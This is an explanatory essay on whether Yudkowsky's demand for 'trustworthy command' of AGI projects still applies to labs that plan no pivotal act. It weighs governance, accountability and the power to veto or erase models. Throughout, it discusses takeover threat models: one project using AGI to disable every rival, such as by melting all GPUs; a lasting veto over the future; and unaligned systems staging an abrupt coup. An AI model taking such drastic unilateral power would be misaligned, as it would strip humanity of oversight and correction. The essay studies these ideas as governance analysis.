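# Does trustworthy command of an AGI project still matter if no lab plans a pivotal act?

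## What "trustworthy command" meant and the plan it was written for

"Trustworthy command" is a requirement for organisations that try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The chain of command is the people and bodies whose orders decide what the organisation does with its AI, from the board of directors down to the engineers. Command is trustworthy if they can be trusted to use that control well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, listed it first among six requirements in November 2017. Today it would apply to the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

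Yudkowsky had been complaining that there was "no good guy group in AGI", no project that a researcher who cared about the common good could join. When an AI researcher asked him what a good project would need, he wrote the list as an informal reply. It stayed unpublished until 30 May 2022, when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger explained in the comments that MIRI's staff had tried several times to rewrite the draft, never liked the result, and eventually released it almost unchanged, with reminders of its date added throughout.

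So the document records Yudkowsky's view at the time, and his position and MIRI's have since changed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, looked to an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes the institute's work since 2024 as making the case for a global halt.

The six qualities, in Yudkowsky's order:

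- Trustworthy command: a chain of command fit to hold legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, which includes the AI itself once it is running.
- Research closure: the ability to keep code and ideas inside a trusted part of the organisation, so that they do not get out by default.
- Strong operational security: enough protection that, say, a foreign intelligence agency cannot take the code, or information that would let it rebuild the code within a year or so.
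- Common good commitment: a credible commitment, from leaders and staff, to the welfare of people alive now and to a good long-run future.
- Alignment mindset: someone with real authority who can invent new ways to align an AGI (to make it do what its builders intend without disaster), and a staff who expect this to be terribly hard.
- Requisite resources: enough computers, researchers and private insights for a lead of a year or more over less careful competitors.

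### Two kinds of control and four levels

Legal control is the formal right to decide, which people hold through votes, contracts, statutes or office. Practical control (Yudkowsky wrote "pragmatic") is the ability to make a decision happen or to stop it, through access, staff loyalty, money or computers. One person can have much more of one than of the other, and his own example turns on this. In November 2017 Elon Musk sat on OpenAI's board, where he was one member among several. If Musk could in practice sway a majority of that board, Yudkowsky wrote, then OpenAI did not meet even the lowest level of trustworthy command. (Musk left the board in February 2018.)

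The researcher had asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like. Yudkowsky said he tended to sort things sharply into adequate and not adequate, but he described four levels anyway.

The *token* level only requires that people who reject the basics have no legal or practical power. Yudkowsky meant people who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI, or who want an AGI in every household. His examples were Musk, who had apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI in December 2015, and Larry Page, then head of Google's parent company. Yudkowsky thought Page expected AGI to turn out friendly by itself, and was therefore liable to see alignment work as an attempt to keep AI "chained up".

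To reach *improving*, a project needs a contract in which the board hands control of the intellectual property to a closed group of researchers who understand the alignment problem. This is still short of adequate. It takes legal control away from a board that may not understand the danger, but it doesn't change the board itself.

At the *adequate* level, every board member and everyone else in the command structure must be fully aware of how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board must also accept that the technical leaders keep disk-erasure measures ready in case the board suddenly decides to open-source the AI anyway. MIRI later restated this requirement more plainly in a reply under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a discussion of the institute's strategy, saying that leaders without technical roles cannot interfere, and will not object, if the technical leaders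 need to delete a code base or abort the project.

*Excellent* depends on people outside the organisation, because it requires that no local authority poses a risk of stepping in and undoing the safety measures. Yudkowsky had no idea how to reach this level without making matters worse. His one example was the government of Iceland suddenly realising how serious the situation had become and offering a project official approval and security, and he thought that trying to arrange this would probably do harm.

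These levels require little of the commanders' morals. They require that commanders understand the danger and be willing to keep out of the way. Good intentions fall under common good commitment. Its token level requires little more than that the leaders refrain from openly praising dictatorship with themselves in charge. Its adequate level requires that they have enough moral humility not to do everything that seems to them a good idea, and that they put first not destroying humanity or "wounding its spirit". A chain of command would have to meet both standards to be trustworthy in the ordinary sense.

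The qualities also conflict. Military-grade security would count as excellent protection for the code, but only bodies that command military force can provide it, and Yudkowsky doubted that any of them could offer trustworthy command. He had the same worry about a single worldwide AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project could spend ten extra years on alignment, but he still told his reader not to try to create it. He thought it would probably become one more dangerous competitor, and if it did align an AGI, he feared suffering on an astronomical scale "given the probable command structure". He also thought a sound project could not rescue a weak one by merging with it, because the combined project would get roughly the lower of the two grades.

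### The plan

The levels are demanding because of what Yudkowsky expected the project to do. MIRI (2017) published the outline within weeks, in its December fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. MIRI argued that for the long-run future to go well, humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what a good future is, and must first end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody may destroy the world with AGI. That requires a powerful new technology, and the most likely way to get it in time is to have an early AGI develop it. The AGI should have only the abilities it needs for the job, because each additional ability is one more thing to align. Its developer should be an "operationally adequate" project with a technological lead. MIRI's definition of "operationally adequate" is close to Yudkowsky's list and includes trustworthy command.

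MIRI did not believe that any such project existed. Yudkowsky guessed that saving the Earth might become possible if DeepMind closed off a group within the company, secured it properly, somehow gained the right mindset there and allowed trustworthy command of it. He thought OpenAI was further behind. MIRI was not proposing to build the AGI itself. *Two clarifications* describes the chain as what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well.

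The step that ends the acute risk period is now called a pivotal act, a single decisive action, taken by one project with its AI, that stops anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote of "a minimal act that ensures nobody else will destroy the world shortly thereafter". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post about the term's drift, quotes a more ambitious formal definition, an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". It adds that most people seem to have picked up the term from context after MIRI released a series of conversations held in 2021.

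The standard example comes from one of those conversations, between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on 5 September 2021. Ngo, an AI researcher, had asked what sort of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered that even in the best case, only a few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would increase its power to a lethal level. He argued that one of the first few therefore had to use their AGI to prevent this. The act had to require very powerful AI, since otherwise people could already do it. As an illustration, he proposed releasing self-replicating nanometre-scale machines into the open air and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI.

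He did not think melting GPUs was the best choice. It would take a great deal of alignment work, and he had a safer act in mind, which he didn't name because it was also far outside what was politically acceptable. Using GPUs as the example let him answer anyone who was outraged with "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." He used the example again in a comment on the 2022 publication, this time for computing clusters with more than four GPUs, and again said that he wouldn't actually do it. He disclaimed only the melting of GPUs, not pivotal acts in general, which he considered necessary for anyone to survive.

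### From one act to a lasting veto

A project that melted the GPUs and then dissolved would need trustworthy commanders only briefly. In Yudkowsky's argument, the commanders have power over events for much longer, starting before the act.

In the scenario he thought most likely, the project has to spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough to perform the act. Throughout that year, anyone with the code could strip out the safeguards, trade away transparency for capability, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He drew on this to justify closure and security. If the code reached several intelligence agencies, the command of at least one would get the alignment question wrong, and each would fear the others. In a chat with invited guests in September 2021 Yudkowsky gave an example: China, Russia and France steal copies, China and Russia sensibly leave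 theirs alone, France hands its copy to three French companies, and everybody dies. (His preface to the transcript passes on a reminder from Andrew Critch, later a critic of pivotal acts, that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling.)

The danger year also matters for command, because a board vote to publish the code has the same effect as someone stealing it. That is why the adequate level allows for erasing the disks, and why Musk's enthusiasm for open-sourcing counted so heavily.

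Suppose the project gets through the year and performs its act. The AGI that did the work is "task-directed", meaning it carries out particular jobs for its operators. They have kept it far below superintelligence, given up capability to see what it is doing, and tightly limited its power to modify itself. These restraints make it safer, but they leave it unable to defend anyone against an unrestricted superintelligence. It also could not watch over other AGI projects while leaving them free to do useful work, so long as they built nothing fatal. Its operators have to supervise it constantly, and they can barely run it without accidentally creating an unaligned superintelligence.

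Suppose somebody wants to use AGI for something else, such as a hard problem in science or engineering. Yudkowsky argued that running their project on the existing AGI would be far simpler and safer than letting them run their own under extremely strict monitoring. All superhuman science and engineering would then pass through one system, and whoever commands that system could refuse a project. Yudkowsky called this "a single effective veto point". He also considered a milder case, in which other groups do get AGI and someone monitors them very closely. A central authority would still have the power to stop anyone from using AGI in ways that might destroy the world.

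The holder of the veto could block the steps by which Yudkowsky hoped the long-run future would become good. His examples were copying human minds into computers, raising human intelligence, and building a cleaner, more stable AGI to carry out "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. If the command structure disliked these steps, nobody else could go ahead, and "all future astronomical value can be permanently lost". He imagined a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth, long before, "decided or voted" that minds running on computers were not real people. He thought this was plausibly much worse than extinction. He also saw an appeal to democratic legitimacy as self-defeating if it left almost everyone who would ever live without a vote.

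Mitchell Porter, commenting on the 2022 publication, described the plan as one in which the first organisation to get AGI takes over the world and installs "a benevolent interim regime", and said that anyone in such a position becomes a kind of world government. Bensinger thought "taking over the world" was the wrong comparison. He said the pause was meant to give humanity the option of waiting, and might include a long debate between the AGI's operators and everyone else about what to do next. In his view, the operators' personal values were not supposed to count for more than other people's. But he granted that getting there involved "serious risks and moral hazards", whether a company, a government or a group of governments ran the AGI.

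## The argument that the demand lapses without a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wanted trustworthy commanders for a project that would carry out a pivotal act and then hold a veto over much of the future. A lab with no such ambition looks more like an ordinary company, and it is fair to ask why its chain of command should meet a special standard. Spelled out, the argument that it needn't has three premises and a conclusion:

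1. Yudkowsky derived the demand for trustworthy command from a plan in which one project acts decisively with its AI.
2. No leading lab has that plan.
3. Without the plan, the mistakes of a lab's commanders are limited, and other people can correct them.
4. So a lab needs only ordinary corporate governance: a board, shareholders, auditors and the law.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that mistakes are limited and correctable. Even if Yudkowsky derived the demand for trustworthy command from the plan for a pivotal act, and no lab has such a plan, that removes only one reason for the demand, and there may be others. Someone who installed a smoke alarm because of a wood stove should keep it after selling the stove if the house also has old wiring.

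### Which requirements depend on the plan

The argument is right about where the demand came from: in MIRI's 2017 outline, trustworthy command is a step towards ending the acute risk period. But some of the requirements depend on the plan much more than others.

The need for a long lead over rivals depends heavily on the plan for a pivotal act, because the project had to spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures and still act first. If many institutions share the work of making the world safe, none of them has to be a year ahead of all the others. Each still needs time to make its own systems safe, but it could get that time from an agreement with its competitors.

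Without a pivotal act there are other developers, so no single company has a veto either. A company that dislikes the idea of copying human minds into computers cannot stop another from trying it. Without that veto, most of the astronomical stakes that Yudkowsky attached to the question of command disappear.

Dropping the pivotal act does not remove the core of the "adequate" level, which is a board that will let its technical leaders erase the disks before it can publish the code. That requirement, which doesn't mention a pivotal act, follows from the belief that a copy of the AI without its safeguards could destroy the world, whatever its developer meant to use it for. A company that only wants to sell a coding assistant has the same problem if the model behind it is dangerous enough. The lowest level, which keeps power away from people who reject the whole idea of alignment, rests on the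 same belief.

People who reject pivotal acts can hold this belief too. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thought Yudkowsky's stories of rapid doom from a single failure were very unlikely to come true, and he expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Yet he agreed that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. He also thought an AI catastrophe might well look like an abrupt coup. Someone with these views can reject pivotal acts and still want a board that won't remove the safeguards.

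How much this matters depends on how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. If it could do little, the argument succeeds for the lab that owns it, at least for this requirement.

### Whether any lab has the plan

The claim that labs do not want to carry out pivotal acts comes largely from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who published two posts against such acts in 2022. In the earlier post, he wrote that dozens of people, mostly in or near the effective altruism and rationalist communities, had made the case to him for forcibly shutting down other projects. Some were joking, but at least a dozen turned out to be serious when he pressed them. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to espouse the idea, and that he was relieved that every successful research group he had talked to was unconvinced by it. In the June post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*,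 Critch (2022) repeated that no currently successful lab was oriented on pivotal acts, "at least not all on their own".

This is one well-connected person's testimony about the labs of 2022. Because of its closing qualification, a lab that planned to act together with a government would not contradict it.

Some evidence from inside a lab also supports this argument. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team rated a list of Yudkowsky's claims, and the necessity of a pivotal act was among the claims they disagreed with most. They rejected the idea that a small number of actors would end the danger through one discrete, unilateral action, but they accepted that somebody has to end the acute risk period. One of them mostly agreed with the claim as stated but disliked the word "act" because it suggests a single fast move. Another disagreed strongly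 and thought AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment. This respondent expected a tiny group to want a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, and the vast majority of the world to oppose building it.

The eight spoke for themselves, not for the company, and they did not command it. When a reader asked whether the team could stop a project, a member replied that it could make recommendations and give input but could not shut projects down. The survey's organiser later guessed that the team's opinions had probably not changed much, but had not repeated the survey.

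Critch also gave labs reasons not to plan a pivotal act, and the problems he described begin long before anyone carries one out. He imagined an institution that aims to shut down all its rivals by force, which for him included hacking their systems, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, and threatening them. It would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would get on badly with neighbouring institutions, and as the team grew they would start to distrust one another too, since not every new hire would share the outlook. When the powerful technology arrived, they would feel pressure to use it fast, before a competitor could stop them.

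As people change jobs, other labs learn of the plan and begin to fear for their property and even their physical safety. They conclude that the winner will take everything, and they accept more risk to get there first. Critch added that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who will violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good, because one of them may one day leave with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against their own employer.

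If he is right, recruiting for a pivotal act makes a chain of command less trustworthy, and a lab that gives up the idea should find sound command easier to achieve. But by the same reasoning, if a known plan frightens rivals into racing, a lab that had one would keep quiet about it. It is therefore safer to claim that no lab professes such a plan than that no lab has one. Bensinger, replying under Critch's post, guessed that most people who think a pivotal act is necessary are also unwilling to say so, because they fear the reaction. He objected to any norm that would make such views harder to voice.

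### Pivotal processes and the replies

Critch still wanted the outcome that a pivotal act would impose, but he proposed reaching it through a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the change together. His example was an "AI immune system" for the internet, in which computers everywhere become much more secure and a network of devices could disable, with an electromagnetic pulse, any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the devices and others installing them on their own territory.

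Critch thought this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to staff a lab with people who think like villains. He did not predict that it would succeed, and he granted that it involved a great many coordination problems. In the earlier post he had suggested how it might begin. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they can then help bring in regulation. Critch was willing for humanity to have a way of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers planning to build it.

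Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked whether anyone could be sure that the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how scary such measures are. A proposal can sound less scary simply because its author has left the steps vague. Another commenter worried about false alarms and asked what a US-based system would do if it suspected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

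A pivotal process spreads the power to act over more people, which is a real gain because each can refuse to go along with the rest. But somebody still decides when to fire the emitters. For a lab that takes part, the demand for trustworthy command is smaller and shared with its partners, but it still applies.

Bensinger's main reply was that time would be short. He expected that once some group worked out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process was complete by then. Careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, and every added partner or procedure would slow them further. He was happy to look for gentler acts than melting GPUs. He liked the idea of using AGI to make fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.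 He didn't want to rule out acts beforehand, but he wrote that humanity should choose a process if the search showed it was the most promising option.

This is less drastic than destroying the world's chips, but it still gives one group an ongoing power to watch everyone else's AI and interfere with it. Whoever controlled the copies would need to be trustworthy for as long as the copies ran.

Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous and how well governments and companies can cooperate. The DeepMind survey listed both among the cruxes. One respondent thought that Western labs could feasibly cooperate, and that this alone might end the acute risk period or at least buy time. If Bensinger is closer to the truth, a lab with no plan for a pivotal act today may want one later.

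### Intention and capacity

A lab's intentions are those of the people now in charge, but its capacity to act comes from its models, computers and staff, and passes to whoever is in charge next. A board can change its mind quickly, and it can also sell the company or lose control of it.

Christiano argued that many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts involve a lab that gains overwhelming hard power and then uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the lab dictate a whole new world order, he argued, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano meant this as a reason not to seek such power, but the argument about what the power allows also applies to a lab that gained it through ordinary commercial competition, without planning to. The lab's commanders would have the same options as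 Yudkowsky's project, including a pivotal act, and if outsiders could not stop them, the outcome would depend on what they chose to do.

People's intentions can also depend on circumstances. One participant in the debate with Bensinger expected AGI to arrive fairly late and in many places at once, and hoped to prevent disaster by solving the technical problems and persuading influential people to adopt the solutions. They would be "much more open to dramatic pivotal acts" if a lab invented a single AGI that could destroy the world relatively soon. A lab's leaders could likewise sincerely say today that they plan no pivotal act, then become more open to one in that situation.

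In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI. He said this had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", with some randomness in which few people end up leading the companies. A month earlier, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, Amodei had ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He wrote that they control large datacenters, train the frontier models and know best how to use them. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle use their products to brainwash. He thought their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

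The capacity Amodei described falls short of the power to shut down every other AGI project, and he was not announcing a plan to use it. But his account counts against the idea that a lab can safely be treated as an ordinary company as long as its leaders have no grand plan.

Published principles are also an incomplete safeguard, since they may cover less than they seem to. Anthropic has written a constitution that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical essay in the California Law Review, objects that this document does not govern the version the company supplies to the US military. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic refused. If the essay is right about the constitution's scope, that refusal depended on the company's leaders, and different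 leaders might have decided otherwise.

### A yardstick for commanders' mistakes

That leaves the claim that without a pivotal act, commanders' mistakes are limited and others can correct them. There is a respectable case for it. One commenter in the argument over pivotal acts compared AI with a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe mostly by adding layers of defence at many points, so that one failure does not spread, and only rarely does a heroic intervention save the day. If the world's defences against AI come to look like that, no single commander's error should be fatal. (The comparison has a darker side. At Chernobyl, the operators had themselves disabled some of the safety systems.)

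Christiano also thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond to the possibility. That is a good reason to expect correction when a lab tries something enormous and somebody notices, but a weaker reason to expect it when a lab quietly makes a decision that no government hears about.

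To compare different kinds of decision, it helps to have a rough formula:

expected harm = number of decisions × chance of a bad one × severity × (1 − chance of outside correction)

Here outside correction means that courts, regulators, rivals, customers or the public undo a bad decision before the harm is permanent. The last factor is the share of bad decisions that are not corrected this way. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Severity is on a scale where 100 is the worst harm a botched pivotal act could do.

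| Kind of decision | Number | Chance of a bad one | Severity | Share left uncorrected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Internal decisions | 50 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Public releases | 50 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A lab that planned a pivotal act would also make the other hundred decisions, so its total is 13.5. Without the plan, the total falls to 3.5, so on these numbers the argument is right about roughly three-quarters of the problem.

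The rest depends heavily on correction. Without the last factor, every row comes to 10. Fifty smaller decisions that nobody can reverse are then as bad as one pivotal act, and the public releases look harmless only because outsiders catch nineteen mistakes in twenty. Anyone defending ordinary governance has to show that outsiders can discover a lab's bad decisions and reverse them in time.

The severity figure matters just as much. If 100 stands for the loss of humanity's whole future, 10 is far worse than anything an ordinary company's board could cause. A sceptic might say that a bad internal decision would lose the company money and embarrass it, and put the severity at 0.1. The expected harm from internal decisions then falls from 3 to 0.03, and the case for holding them to special standards mostly disappears. Much of the dispute over trustworthy command is about this number, which should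 rise as models become more capable.

In the formula, more trustworthy command lowers the chance of a bad decision. If better commanders halve that chance, expected harm falls by 5 for the pivotal act, 1.5 for the internal decisions and 0.25 for the public releases. Better correction also reduces expected harm. Raising the chance of correcting a bad internal decision from 0.7 to 0.85 lowers it by the same 1.5. So a society that isn't sure it will get good commanders can work on correction instead, and it needs good commanders most where correction is weakest.

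The formula leaves out several things, including harm that a decision fails to prevent. Bensinger distinguished between a choice that is less likely to cause a bad outcome and one that is less likely to be followed by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but much more harm followed from the lack of testing. If he is right that the world probably needs a pivotal act, harm could also follow from a lab's decision not to attempt one, yet the formula scores that decision as zero.

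It also treats outside intervention as purely helpful, whereas Yudkowsky's "excellent" level guards against outsiders who undo good safety measures.

Errors in the fifty internal decisions may also be correlated, because the same few people make all of them. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one was bad would be about 64%, and on average one would be. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that these people are badly wrong about something basic, in which case they get all fifty wrong. The expected harm is still 3, but in the bad case the harm before correction is 500, five times the table's figure for a pivotal act, and outsiders have to correct fifty mistakes at once.

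Worse, bad commanders may be harder to correct, because they have more to hide. Suppose a lab has a one-in-ten chance of having bad commanders, who get a fifth of their internal decisions wrong and hide their mistakes, so that outsiders miss 90% of them. Good commanders, for simplicity, get nothing wrong. The average chance of a bad decision is still 0.02, as in the table. But bad commanders would do 90 units of harm, so the expected harm is 9, three times the figure in the table and nearly as much as for the pivotal act.

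## Shielding commanders and holding them to account

Better commanders and better outside correction can each reduce the harm from a lab's decisions, but measures that protect good commanders often make correction harder. If nobody can overrule a lab's board, neither reckless nor sensible outsiders can change its decisions. Whether this makes the board's command more or less trustworthy depends on what "trustworthy" means.

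### Sound, reliable, accountable

Someone who calls a chain of command trustworthy may mean that its commanders are *sound*, in that they understand the danger and want good things for other people. An army officer would more likely mean that the chain is *reliable*, so that subordinates carry out whatever the commanders decide. A voter or shareholder may mean that the commanders are *accountable*, and have to explain their decisions to someone who can find out what they did and reverse or punish it.

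Accountability requires more than openness. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor owes an explanation to a particular forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A lab that publishes hundreds of pages about its models is not accountable in this sense, because publication alone gives nobody the job of questioning it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, also separate accountability from checks and balances. Checks stop an action beforehand by requiring someone else's cooperation, while accountability comes afterwards, although fear of punishment may deter people earlier.

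A chain of command can have any one of these qualities without the others. The background note to Yudkowsky's document describes Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general in the First World War, who kept sending men against trenches defended with barbed wire and machine guns. When desertions spread, he had his own soldiers executed, and the offensive went on for two and a half years. His army carried out his orders, with terrible losses, but he badly misunderstood the war.

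Credit Suisse was accountable without being sound. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and expressed concerns for years, yet the bank still collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A lab could also be sound but unreliable, if its directors understood alignment perfectly but its engineers, in a hurry, connected a model to the internet against their orders. A lab with a loyal staff and a wise founder who held all the votes would be sound and reliable but not accountable, because nobody could do anything if the founder stopped being wise.

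### Why the mission favoured insulation

The 2017 levels mostly require commanders to be sound and then protect that soundness. Even the lowest level of common good commitment rules out a project directly answerable to Trump or Putin. The worldwide project that Yudkowsky considered unrealistic would also have had to be independent of the United Nations Security Council.

This resembles what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls a selection model, in which people choose an agent who already wants what they want and then spend little effort on monitoring and punishing. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), she argues that the model is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. A secretive project preparing a pivotal act meets all three conditions. Accountability would also be of little use, since a botched act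 might leave nobody to hold an inquiry.

But selection only works if the people choosing can recognise a competent and honest agent, and Yudkowsky thought that most could not. He cited "Graham's Design Paradox", roughly the idea that people who lack good judgement in a field can't recognise it in others. He argued that people with ordinary caution may not recognise deeper caution, and that the naive cannot tell useful paranoia from "suits making empty statements about risk and safety". He concluded that a new project would essentially have to depend on trusting him, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano, but this doesn't help people who don't already know whom to trust.

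A lab that plans no pivotal act makes decisions over many years, and the world survives most of its mistakes, so outsiders can judge its commanders by their record. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes two benefits of judging agents this way. Principals (the people on whose behalf an agent acts) can replace bad agents with better ones, and agents behave better because they want to stay. Both benefits depend on the agent having more decisions to make. Insulating commanders in a way that suited a single irreversible act would prevent a lab's owners, courts or regulators from learning from its errors and correcting them.

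A lab can still face a single irreversible decision without planning a pivotal act, though, and publishing a dangerous model is one.

### Staff who would erase the model

Suppose a lab's board votes to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The lab's engineers believe the model could help a small group kill millions of people. They can destroy every copy tonight, before the release, but once strangers have copied the weights, no court can get them back.

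If the engineers are right about the danger, soundness favours erasing the model. Reliability favours obeying the board unless it agreed to erasure beforehand. Yudkowsky's provision is meant to secure that agreement, so that the chain of command has accepted what would otherwise be a mutiny. Accountability is harder to satisfy because both sides are about to do something irreversible, and dismissing the engineers afterwards would not restore the model.

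*Binding the Self* (2023), a philosophical article about "Ulysses contracts", discusses how much an individual's earlier agreement should count, and a similar question arises for a board. In these contracts, someone authorises another person to hold them to their present intentions and ignore a later change of mind, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The article argues that the earlier wish has authority only insofar as it better expresses the values the person still has when the time comes. A board fits this condition fairly well if it panics but still fears what it always feared, but not if it has spent a year studying evidence that the model is harmless. Yudkowsky wrote of a board that "suddenly" decides to open-source the AI, which suggests panic, but the engineers would have to judge whether their own board had panicked or reconsidered.

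A board's membership also changes, and the directors who agreed to erasure may all have left by the time anyone uses it. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. New directors could fairly complain that their predecessors had given the staff a veto over them. To bind them, the provision would need a more durable basis than the old board's consent, such as the company's charter or a law.

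There is also the question of how many people hold the button. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if several well-meaning people can each take an initiative on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best. Say that five engineers can each erase a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it necessary. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. If three of the five must agree, it falls to about 0.1%. The rule costs something when the model really is dangerous. If each engineer then has an 80% chance of seeing the danger, three will agree about 94% of the time, whereas a single willing engineer is almost certain to exist. (The numbers are invented, and colleagues who talk to each other all day are not independent.)

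The unilateralist's curse counts against boards as well as engineers. If several labs have similar models, the most optimistic board can make the decision for everyone by publishing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and his co-authors, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their advice to conform.

Even when publishing the weights could lead to mass death, locking them in place for a month while someone outside the company examined the dispute would prevent most of the harm that erasing them would, without destroying anything. Erasure is better only if the board could break the lock or the outsider would be as reckless as the board.

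### A safety team overruled by its board

Suppose that the safety team advises against releasing a model commercially, and the board listens, disagrees and lawfully votes to release it. Something like this may happen soon. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff with direct knowledge of the implications feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

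A reliable team would object and then comply, as democracies ask their armed forces to do. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations* cites democratic theory for the principle that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) calls the civilians' "right to be wrong" the principal norm for democracies, and admits that it puts military professionalism under strain.

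A company's board probably doesn't have the same right. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability to the people who entrusted someone with power from accountability to the people affected by its use. An elected government's domestic decisions mostly affect the people who gave it power. A board gets its power from shareholders, but a dangerous release could hurt anyone. Shareholders' authority to let directors make mistakes with their money doesn't extend to risking other people's lives.

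Judged by soundness, whichever side is right should prevail, and the safety team probably knows more about the hazard. That doesn't justify leaking the model or sabotaging the release. Grant and Keohane observe that judges get their power from others but have a duty to resist them when obeying would distort the law. A lab could give its safety team similar written authority to delay releases above a stated level of risk, and no power over anything else. The team would then be acting within the chain of command when it delayed a release.

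Then the team would need to answer to someone too. Researchers at the leading labs already have considerable practical control that no charter gives them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes this control to the scarcity of top researchers, the most sought-after of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Their employer can still discipline them, and around the same time OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. People outside the company may welcome the researchers' influence today, but they cannot hold the researchers to account for it.

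Accountability would require the board to take responsibility for its decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting a record before the decision takes effect. It would list who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. If the board overrides a warning, the record names the person responsible. Reviewers later check whether that person disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. They don't judge by results, since that would reward people for avoiding hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record only produces explanations. The board is held to account only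 if the review can lead to correction or punishment.

### A chief executive who refuses the government

Anthropic's refusal of the Department of Defense's terms is a real example. In a simpler, hypothetical case, a government orders a lab to hand over a model without its safeguards, and the chief executive refuses. The next month, the government orders the lab to halt a dangerous training run, and the chief executive refuses again.

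If the government is right about the training run and wrong about the safeguards, a sound commander refuses only the order to remove the safeguards. Whether the chain of command is reliable depends on where it starts. If it starts with the chief executive, it works both times, because the staff do what the chief executive says. A minister who sees the lab as part of the national defence would say that the chain starts with the government and that it failed both times.

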